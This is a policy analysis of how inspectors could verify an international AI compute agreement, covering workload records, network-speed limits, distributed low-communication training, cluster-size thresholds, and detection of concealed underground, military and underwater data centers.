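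Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference much less useful. Much of its computing goes into generating attempts at a problem, which is inference and can run on separate chips. Only the last stage has a backward pass and an update, which adjust the weights to favor the attempts that a grader scored highly.

If the attempts take up 80 percent of a hidden run on 50,000 chips, a perfect classifier would label 40,000 chips as inference and 10,000 as training. An inspector who counted only the chips labeled as training would find a fifth of the run.

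Inspectors could learn more by tracking where the data goes. Answers to customers leave the building, whereas a model's attempts at training tasks go to a grader and then to the chips that update the model. Those chips periodically send new weights back to the chips generating the attempts. The new weights are limited evidence of training, because companies also update the models they offer to customers.

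*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and that researchers have no comprehensive framework for governing inference. An agreement could instead count all the computing that contributes to a model's new weights, including the attempts the model learns from. Negotiators would then have to decide how to treat ordinary customer conversations that a company later uses for training.

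### Workload records and spot re-computation

To follow the data, inspectors need records that the operator cannot rewrite afterwards. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that could be added to existing servers:

1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and computes hashes of it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
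2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, along with a log of which job each hash belongs to.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
4. Those computers, supplied separately by the two sides and a third party, repeat the declared calculation and compare the result with the record. The inspectors learn little more than whether it matched.

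Checking records at random is an efficient way to find false ones. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5 percent of the records are false, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance and 90 checks give a 99 percent chance, even at a site that handles millions of jobs a day.

Sampling only works for jobs that appear in the records. A hidden job that sent nothing through the tap would never come up in the sample, so inspectors still need compute accounting. They also have to make sure that the servers have no connection that bypasses the tap, and Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and radio sensors to do this.

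Inspectors could also fill a server's memory with random data and demand pieces of it at short notice. A server secretly holding another model would not have room for all the data. But nobody has yet shown that the timing of the replies can reveal whether the data came from that server's memory or its neighbor's.

In late 2026 this system was still a design, with parts at different stages of development. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but a version that lets rival states check each other's electronics still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it. The taps are also easier to fit to inference, where a few hundred chips can work as a self-contained group, than to training, where the whole cluster exchanges data at very high speed. This difference helps at a site that declares only inference for customers, because inspectors could require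 it to keep its chips in small groups.

Re-computing an honestly reported result may not reproduce it exactly, because different chips can round numbers differently. A system called Verde has achieved identical results on several models of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to escape detection in a partial re-run.

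The chips could also keep the records themselves. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced the result. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but, as with location checks, current chips are probably not secure enough against a determined state. Fixing this could mean replacing millions of chips.

### Limits on network speed

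Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical at a site that has declared only inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. In ordinary training of a model with a trillion weights, each group would have to send about two terabytes of corrections at every step. Sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 27 minutes instead of a few seconds. A group running inference and producing 100,000 words of text per second would use about 0.05 percent of the same connection.

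Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check the cables. Inspectors would not need to see any code. That makes it one of the more practical proposals, although it does little about reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts are also text. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would weaken it further.

### Undeclared chips and rooms

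All of these checks apply to chips that inspectors know about, but a declared site can also contain undeclared chips, just as Iraq's Tuwaitha center contained undeclared buildings. The IAEA addresses this through design information verification, in which the state submits plans of a facility and inspectors compare them with the actual building. They first do this during construction, while they can still see what is going into the walls and floors, and repeat it for as long as the facility operates.

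The plans for a data center would have to show the rooms, the electrical and cooling systems, and the network cables. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s would fill 6,250 servers, or more than 1,500 racks at four servers each. Inspectors walking through with an accurate floor plan could hardly miss a room big enough to hold them.

Inspectors could easily miss the hidden chips if they looked only at the site's total power. The chips would draw 64 to 73 MW, about 5 percent of what the declared chips use. Cooling and other overheads vary by far more than that between ordinary facilities, so the extra draw could pass as inefficient cooling. Inspectors would have to trace each power line from the transformer to the racks and measure the power it carries.

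This work requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. A million-chip site has about 125,000 servers, so inspectors would probably open a random sample and use the cameras to check that no equipment moved between visits.

States will want to keep some rooms closed, such as those used for classified work. Inspectors could still measure the electricity and cooling water going into them. A closed room that draws 60 MW contains a large computing cluster or something else that uses as much power, and the state would have to explain which.

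## Training spread over many small sites

A state could divide 100,000 chips among many small sites instead of putting them in one building. Each site would use less power, attract less attention and perhaps fall below the size at which the agreement requires states to declare it. A few years ago this was hardly worth considering, because chips linked by ordinary internet connections would have spent nearly all their time waiting for data from one another.

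### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. They give groups of chips different batches of text, place consecutive layers of the model on different chips, and split the arithmetic inside each layer. Each division requires the chips to exchange results. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that developers assign the heaviest exchanges to the fastest links. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data center tens of gigabytes. A home or office internet connection carries hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the link between servers.

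All copies of the model must also combine their corrections before any of them can begin the next step, so the slowest link limits the speed of the whole training run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo and its successors

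The main solution is to let each site work alone for a long time between exchanges. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper from the same company, sets out the algorithm:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
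2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, records how far its copy has moved and in which direction.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. They move the original weights by this average, plus some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. The result becomes every site's new starting copy.
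6. They return to step 2.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after a round it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the merged weight is 0.92 before momentum is applied. In DiLoCo's experiments, momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

The saving in bandwidth comes from exchanging less often:

bandwidth = weights × bits per weight ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

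For a model with 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If each step takes ten seconds and the sites synchronize at every step, each site has to send 160 gigabits per second. Synchronizing every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, cuts this to 0.32 gigabits per second. Receiving the merged result takes about as much capacity in the other direction.

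Sharing corrections less often also weakens the network limits that inspectors might impose on a declared site. If a trillion-weight model's corrections take 27 minutes to transfer, sending them after every ten-second training step is impractical, but sending them once every 83 minutes is manageable.

Later versions reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model one piece at a time and lets the sites keep training while the data is in transit. It also rounds each number it sends to 4 bits. Clark reports in *Import AI 398* that its developers saw no loss of quality from this in models with up to billions of weights. With Decoupled DiLoCo, sites don't have to wait for one another. Once enough sites have reported, a central server merges the updates it has received, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data.

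Another method, SparseLoCo, sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers and saves the rest for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that it made each exchange more than 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits. The 100-billion-weight example uses 16-bit numbers, so the exchange would be about 73 times smaller. A site that synchronized every 500 steps would then send about 4 megabits per second, similar to one high-definition video stream. Nobody has shown that a large model trains well with this much compression and 500 steps between exchanges. Lidin and colleagues synchronized every 30 steps.

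Even companies with no intention of evading an agreement have reasons to improve these methods. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a single cluster of 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour, whereas with Decoupled DiLoCo a fault interrupts only one group of chips. Power is another reason. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Inspectors should therefore expect the technique to keep improving, and traffic between legitimate data centers to look more and more like distributed training.

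### The largest distributed runs

Published training runs conducted over the internet are still tiny compared with frontier training. The compute figures for Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B in this table use the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one.

| Run | Weights | Participants | Compute (FLOP) | Reported efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites | 6 × 10²² | 18% of the time spent communicating |
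| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5% of the time spent communicating |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over the whole run | 2.6 × 10²² | 37% less text processed per unit of computing power |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 chips in five US data centers | 7 × 10²⁰ | About 35% slower |

Covenant-72B used the most compute. In each round, its participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, over connections no faster than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but was a little dated by 2026.

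GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the reference cluster's run would take more than 600 times as much. Covenant-72B also used much less hardware. Twenty participants with the minimum of eight Nvidia B200 chips each would have had roughly 400 H100-equivalents in total, though some brought more.

The number of weights can be a misleading measure of progress. Orion-100B was larger than Covenant-72B, but Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that its developers stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. They wanted to show that the system worked, a much smaller goal than training a useful model. DiLoCoX reached 107 billion weights, but its developer, 0G, describes a 4,000-step test on a simulated connection.

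Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B also divided the model's layers among participants, so nobody needed enough memory for the whole model. This lets very small sites take part, but they have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly, and both projects relied on heavy compression to do this. Orion-100B reduced each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports the best test between real data centers, in which Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training.

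Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralized training runs was growing 20-fold per year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last, because volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough hardware. A state would be less constrained, because it can buy or requisition chips. The published runs are small because of their budgets as well as the difficulty of the technique, so their size isn't good evidence of what a state could do.

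Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the first stage of training. INTELLECT-2, for example, improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model using attempts at problems gathered from more than 800 nodes. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts used four times as much compute as training on them.

### Replacing the reference cluster

The reference cluster draws 130 to 150 MW. At the midpoint of 140 MW, the operator could replace it with 140 sites of 1 MW, 28 of 5 MW or 14 of 10 MW, with each megawatt powering about 700 H100s. These figures leave out cooling and assume that splitting the run causes no losses.

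Distributed training loses efficiency in two ways. Chips sit idle while the sites exchange data, and this is the loss most developers report. The sites' copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges, so each FLOP improves the merged model less, and averaging two good copies can produce a model worse than either.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the combined effect of these learning losses by multiplying a separate factor for each. Having sites work alone between exchanges reduces training efficiency by around 2 to 10 percent in the runs he modeled, and compressing the updates lowers it by about 1 percent. Merging many copies of the model usually reduces efficiency much more, leaving between 15 and 90 percent of the original. This last loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger.

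Epoch AI offers a simpler rule, based on experiments in which going from one node to eight had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as one data center. Applying this rule to the reference cluster gives:

| | 1 MW sites | 5 MW sites | 10 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s per site | 700 | 3,600 | 7,100 |
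| Sites with no efficiency loss | 140 | 28 | 14 |
| Days needed by that many sites, after the loss | 236 | 172 | 151 |
| Sites needed to finish in 90 days, after the loss | 460 | 63 | 27 |
| Total H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 330,000 | 220,000 | 190,000 |

The rule is a rough extrapolation and may be too pessimistic for large models. In Google DeepMind's tests, training across eight groups of chips matched conventional training for models of up to 9 billion weights. But nobody has published a test with 140 sites of this size, and Rahman's estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 copies.

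If the loss is close to this large, an operator who splits the cluster must either train for longer, which gives inspectors more time to detect the run, or obtain two or three times as many chips, which leaves a larger gap in the chip ledger.

Staff numbers grow with the number of sites. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes about five people, so 14 sites would need at least 70 technicians, 28 sites at least 140, and 140 sites at least 700. The operator could leave the smallest sites unattended much of the time, but not for the whole run, because some faults require someone to replace a part. At Llama 3's fault rate, a site with 700 H100s would have an unexpected fault about every three days, though some of these would need only a restart.

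Most technicians could believe they were maintaining an ordinary business's servers while a small central team ran the training software remotely. Hundreds of people, not counting builders, electricians and landlords, could therefore see the chips while only a few knew about the illegal run. How much each person who saw the chips could tell an inspector depends partly on how the agreement defines a violation.

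Network traffic would probably not reveal the sites. In the 100-billion-weight example, each site would send about 3.5 terabytes a day without compression and under 50 gigabytes with SparseLoCo's compression. Rahman thinks internet monitoring and bandwidth caps would probably be ineffective because a determined developer could get around them.

Long distances between sites are not an obstacle either. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometers through optical fiber. That delay is serious for chips that exchange results many times per second, but trivial for sites that do so every 83 minutes. Low-communication training would also help a state that rents chips through front companies, because chips hosted by different providers could work on the same model without a fast private network between them.

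Splitting the cluster also gives inspectors more places to find. If they have a 30 percent chance of finding the cluster when it is all in one building, 140 small sites would have the same chance of all escaping notice only if each had about a 0.25 percent chance of being found, assuming that the discoveries are independent. For 14 sites, the figure is about 2.5 percent each. But finding one site in 140 would expose less than 1 percent of the computing, and the state could claim it was an isolated lapse.

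### Cluster-size thresholds

An agreement can't register every computer, so it has to set a size below which inspectors ignore a group of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a very low threshold in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would prohibit initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the reference cluster's 3 × 10²⁶.

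*Article II*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together.

The notes to *Article V* explain why the threshold is 16 H100s. That many chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. They cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would be even harder to enforce.

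| Threshold (H100e) | Power of the largest exempt site | Exempt sites needed to hold 100,000 H100e | The notes' view of finding sites this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 to 15 MW | 10 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.3 to 1.5 MW | 100 | Unclear |
| 16 | About 0.02 MW | 6,250 | Difficult |

All of the 1, 5 and 10 MW sites would be far above MIRI's threshold, so the state would violate the treaty just by leaving them unregistered. Inspectors who found 700 unregistered H100s would not have to show what the chips were doing, and a technician who noticed the site was missing from the register would have a violation to report. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, the same sites would be legal until someone proved they were working together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips for this reason.

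A state could keep every group of chips below 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty's definition still covers these groups if they work together, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that inspectors might find one and be unable to prove that it works with others. Low-communication training needs much less than 25 gigabits per second, so the bandwidth test wouldn't detect groups that use it.

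Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimated the hardware cost of training on such small groups for about two years. Passing the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost less than $2 million. Reaching 10²⁵, the European Union's threshold for extra safety duties, would cost $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶, the threshold in a Californian law, would cost $3.8 billion. The reference cluster would reach 10²⁶ in 29 days at a similar price. The low threshold would therefore make a run of 10²⁶ much slower for the same money, but it would do little to stop a run of 10²⁴.

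MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In DiLoCo's basic form, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so a site's memory limits the size of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion weights. MIRI calculates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The operator could still divide the model's layers among sites, but this would further reduce efficiency.

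### Finding chips instead of buildings

Much AI policy assumes that governments can control AI development by watching large data centers, and Clark argues that distributed training breaks this assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an even more sceptical position, that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. This seems largely right for buildings, since a 1 MW site is less conspicuous than a 140 MW site and resembles thousands of ordinary server rooms and workshops.

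MIRI replies that inspectors can look for the chips and the people instead. Under its draft, governments would first locate a very large share of existing chips and move them into monitored facilities, leaving few for a secret network. Whistleblowers could report the rest, and challenge inspections could find equipment or records at one site that lead to others. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

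The argument about chips is the stronger part of this reply, because splitting a cluster does not reduce the number of chips it needs and may double or triple it. However, the initial count would have to be extremely accurate. If it missed 1 percent of the world's chips, those would be enough for one reference cluster, even after the efficiency loss from splitting it into 10 MW sites. Smugglers have probably brought several times that many chips into China, where many of them already belong to scattered owners.

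Small sites are also harder to find if the state itself is cheating. Under the notes to Article V, intelligence agencies are expected to find sites down to about 10,000 chips, while each country's own authorities, overseen by inspectors, track down smaller ones through sales records, interviews and police powers. Those authorities would be useful against a company acting on its own, but a government running the secret network would have them look elsewhere. By the notes' own account, international oversight of the domestic search may not be enough in that case.

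One option is to register the largest data centers within ten days, those above 10,000 chips within the following thirty, and smaller ones later. This schedule would match the inspectors' growing capacity, but it would also give a state several weeks to move chips from large sites to small ones before anyone had counted them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by freezing chip movements and collecting sales records from the first day, even if they could not visit the smaller sites until much later.

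## Underground, military, underwater and disguised sites

A state could also try to hide the whole cluster at one site. This would avoid the efficiency losses of distributed training and require fewer technicians, but the site would have to take in everything the cluster uses and release all of its heat.

### 150 megawatts of heat

The reference cluster's 12,500 servers fill about 3,100 racks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites roughly 2,000 square meters for a facility a tenth as large, which suggests 20,000 square meters for the cluster, or nearly three soccer fields. Commercial developers often use far more room. A 100 MW data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters. The servers would arrive in about 80 truckloads, and the transformers, cables, pumps and cooling equipment would need many more.

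A roof hides most of this once it is installed. The heat is harder to hide, because the operator has to carry it away as fast as the chips produce it:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1,200 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees as it passes through the building, removing 150 MW of heat takes about 8,300 cubic meters of air per second. Water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat per degree as the same volume of air, so 3.6 cubic meters per second, the flow of a small river, would be enough if the water warmed by 10 degrees. Cooling towers would evaporate about 5,400 tonnes of water a day.

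Storing the heat on site is not realistic. Over 90 days it adds up to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, enough to warm about 26 million cubic meters of rock by 20 degrees, and rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb it. Wasil and colleagues therefore considered infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, though they also listed building underground and sending the heat into a large body of water as ways to evade detection.

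### What satellites have detected

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is the most detailed public account of what ordinary satellite photographs show. In images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters, an analyst can pick out the main hall, the electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large round fans of cooling towers. Seeing the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers usually requires a resolution better than 30 centimeters. Nothing inside the building is visible at any resolution.

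An image from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards at Ajman, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. By October, free images with 10-meter pixels showed the site's perimeter and the start of a road. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

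Construction is easier to see than operation because it changes a large area of land over many months. It also briefly exposes the interior, and the foundations can reveal how many rows of racks the builder plans. Once the roof is on, the only visible activity may be cars in the parking lot. But satellite companies keep their old images, so an analyst who becomes suspicious of a finished building can examine images of its construction.

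Estimating the size of a finished site is less precise. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and works out how much heat they could remove, but an image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning. For Colossus, the method gave 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The gap between the low and high estimates is at least twice the reference cluster's power demand.

The analyst already knew where Ajman and Colossus were. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images alone can find even very large data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look too generic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses news and earlier research as well as images to find candidates. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of Epoch AI's sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten,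 the sites Epoch AI has mapped hold 15 percent of the world's AI chips, although Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

Automated searches may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. They attribute the difference to cooling. A 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants out of proportion to the building, while a 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

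The reference cluster is about fifteen times larger than the 10 MW cutoff, which is encouraging. But this was a single test, and it did not involve deliberate concealment. A national search would also depend on the false alarm rate. If a country has a million large buildings and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them, inspectors have 10,000 to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors could not rule it out with full confidence.

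Thermal images seem to offer a more direct test, since an empty warehouse produces no waste heat. Friedland (2025) found that a data center in Atlanta was visibly warmer than its surroundings in a Landsat 8 satellite image. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released a much sharper one of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that heat stood out at the rooftop chillers and transformers, and that SatVu said this showed which equipment was under load. The image could not have shown whether the chips were mining bitcoin or training a model.

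Coarser images can be misleading. A University of Cambridge team used 500-meter data to study 8,472 data centers and reported that the land around them warmed by an average of 2 degrees after they opened. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, replies that concrete roofs and parking lots are enough to explain the warming. The blogger Andy Masley calculated that if sunlit roofs and pavement are 20 degrees warmer than grass, covering a tenth of a pixel with them raises the pixel's average temperature by 2 degrees. He also calculated that waste heat from a 100 MW site would warm the ground within 1.6 kilometers by only 0.02 to 0.05 degrees.

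This criticism is convincing, though Masley could not explain why the measured temperature jumped when the data centers opened instead of rising during construction. A warm patch in a coarse image is therefore weak evidence of computing. Inspectors would learn more from sharp images of the cooling equipment, preferably taken at night, when the sun isn't heating the roofs.

| Sensor | Pixel size | What it detected | What it missed or could not settle |
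|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical | About 50 cm | Halls, substations and cooling towers | Indoor equipment, and often small chillers |
| Free optical | 10 m | Early construction at Ajman | Individual pieces of equipment |
| SatVu thermal | 3.5 m | Working chillers and transformers at Rockdale | The purpose of the computing |
| Landsat 8 thermal | 100 m | A warm data center in Atlanta | Which equipment was producing the heat |
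| NASA thermal data | 500 m | Warming of about 2 degrees at thousands of sites | Whether waste heat caused it |

Exhaust may also reveal sites that generate their own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA satellite detected exhaust from xAI's Colossus 2. Radar satellites can observe construction at night and through cloud, but the Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods that researchers still need to assess for data centers.

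### Underground sites

Several companies already run data centers inside rock. Pionen, a former civil-defense shelter under Stockholm, has only about 1,200 square meters of floor. Green Mountain's site near Stavanger, in a former NATO ammunition store, has a capacity of a few tens of megawatts. The largest example is the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway, a former mineral mine whose owners advertise 120,000 square meters and room for about 200 MW. The reference cluster would fit inside it, so an underground site of this size is physically realistic.

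Rock hides the racks, the staff's movements between rooms and the heat of the building itself, but it doesn't hide the digging. Server halls with 20,000 square meters of floor and 6-meter ceilings have a volume of 120,000 cubic meters. If tunnels and equipment rooms double this, the builder has to remove about 650,000 tonnes of rock, or more than 30,000 truckloads. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the spoil would cover six hectares to a depth of 6 meters. That area is 600 pixels in free satellite images with 10-meter pixels.

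A state could explain the spoil as mining or civil engineering waste, or avoid most of the digging by reusing an old mine. Inspectors would then want a list of large mines and tunnels, as the Additional Protocol requires states to declare their uranium mines. Geophysical sensors, which pick up vibrations and other physical disturbances, might also detect underground construction. Scher and Thiergart list them as a verification method, but Koopmanschap and Barten caution that concealment can suppress the signals.

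An underground data center must still remove its heat. Moving 8,300 cubic meters of air per second at a speed of 10 meters per second would require more than 800 square meters of intake openings and at least as much again for the exhaust, which would be hard to explain as mine ventilation. Lefdal and Green Mountain instead use cold water from a nearby fjord, which needs much smaller openings. Old mines and tunnels near large bodies of water therefore deserve the closest attention, and inspectors with access could measure the temperature of the discharged water.

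The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. Intelligence agencies followed the construction of Fordow for years, even though its roughly 3,000 centrifuges probably needed less than a hundredth of the cluster's power. An underground data center would be much harder to supply and cool. However, the agencies were already looking for such a site and watching Iran closely.

### Military bases and the dispute over Parchin

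A data center on a military base needs no disguise because the base already has guards, restricted airspace and steady truck traffic, and its workers can face prison for talking about their work. The airspace restrictions keep out aircraft, which can take sharper and more oblique pictures than satellites, but satellites can still pass overhead. A large base may draw several tens of megawatts, so another 150 MW for a data center would normally require a new substation and cooling plant, although a naval reactor could supply much of the power without a grid connection.

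A military base's main advantage for hiding a data center is that the state has a legitimate reason to refuse inspectors entry. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because it could make verification much harder. States are likely to want some there anyway, and the parties to an agreement would have to specify whether those count toward its limits.

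The usual compromise is managed access, in which the state may protect its secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state can cover sensitive equipment, remove papers from view and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. This should suit a search for large clusters fairly well, because inspectors can check whether a building contains 3,000 racks without reading any of the screens.

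Inspectors also need quick access, as the IAEA learned at Parchin, a large military complex southeast of Tehran. They visited a few buildings there twice in 2005 and saw nothing unusual. The agency later received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a different building for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. In early 2012 it asked to visit that building, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed workers demolishing nearby structures and removing soil.

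The IAEA's director general finally entered the building in September 2015, after Iranian staff had taken dust samples under the agency's monitoring. He saw signs of recent renovation but no chamber. The samples contained two particles of apparently man-made natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In December the agency reported that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals, and that work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

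The delay lasted about 43 months, long enough for the reference cluster to complete its run fourteen times. Inspectors searching for chips would also find less evidence afterwards than at a nuclear site, because chips leave no telltale particles. The operator could truck the servers away, though removing a substation and 150 MW of cooling equipment would take longer and be easier to see. Satellite images of a hurried clearance would themselves indicate that the state had hidden something, but as at Parchin, they would not show what it was.

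The challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model. It lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state has to let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, and the team can monitor vehicles leaving the site while it waits. The state would have difficulty getting eighty truckloads of servers past the inspectors. The procedure's weakness is political, as no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

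### Underwater data centers

Seawater cools equipment cheaply and hides it from view, so writers on AI agreements have long suggested the sea as a possible hiding place for data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed could train a model and how inspectors might find them.

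An underwater data center is a set of sealed steel pods connected to shore by a power and data cable. Some pods contain nitrogen at normal pressure and pass seawater through heat exchangers. Others are filled with a non-conducting liquid that cools the servers and balances the pressure outside. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers, which drew 240 kilowatts, on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs two pods with about 800 servers off Hainan and hopes to reach 100 pods.

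The reference cluster would be hundreds of times larger than Natick. Teague and colleagues allow 150 to 200 MW for it, divided among 75 to 100 pods covering 1.7 to 9 hectares. Undersea cables already carry more power than that, and cooling would be easier than on land.

Maintenance is the most serious obstacle. At the fault rate of Llama 3's training run, a cluster of this size would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and reconnecting a network part or cleaning dust off an optical fiber, which nobody can do in a sealed pod. Natick's low failure rate is a poor guide because Natick had no AI chips, and a nitrogen atmosphere does not prevent faults in optical links. An operator could install many spare chips and connections, but Teague and colleagues expect this to cause long delays and to make sense only for a state that values concealment above cost.

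They then estimate how much the cluster would warm the water flowing past it:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

Thermal satellites are useful for checking lakes and sheltered inlets for underwater clusters but are unlikely to find one off an open coast. In a calm lake with a current of 0.005 meters per second, a 150 MW cluster warms the water by 0.68 degrees if the heat spreads across a width of 300 meters and mixes to a depth of 35 meters. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, the warming is about 2.4 degrees. Off an open coast, a current of 0.17 meters per second limits the warming to 0.3 degrees, even if a 200 MW cluster heats a strip only 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep. That is within the natural variation of the sea surface temperature, and most coastal currents are faster.

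Sound travels farther. The transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate their combined source level at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, quieter than a typical offshore wind turbine. A listening buoy needs about 75 decibels to detect the hum, so the sound can lose 52 to 72 decibels and still be detected. A simple formula for shallow water gives a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometers, which they narrow to 5 to 20 because the seabed absorbs sound over long distances.

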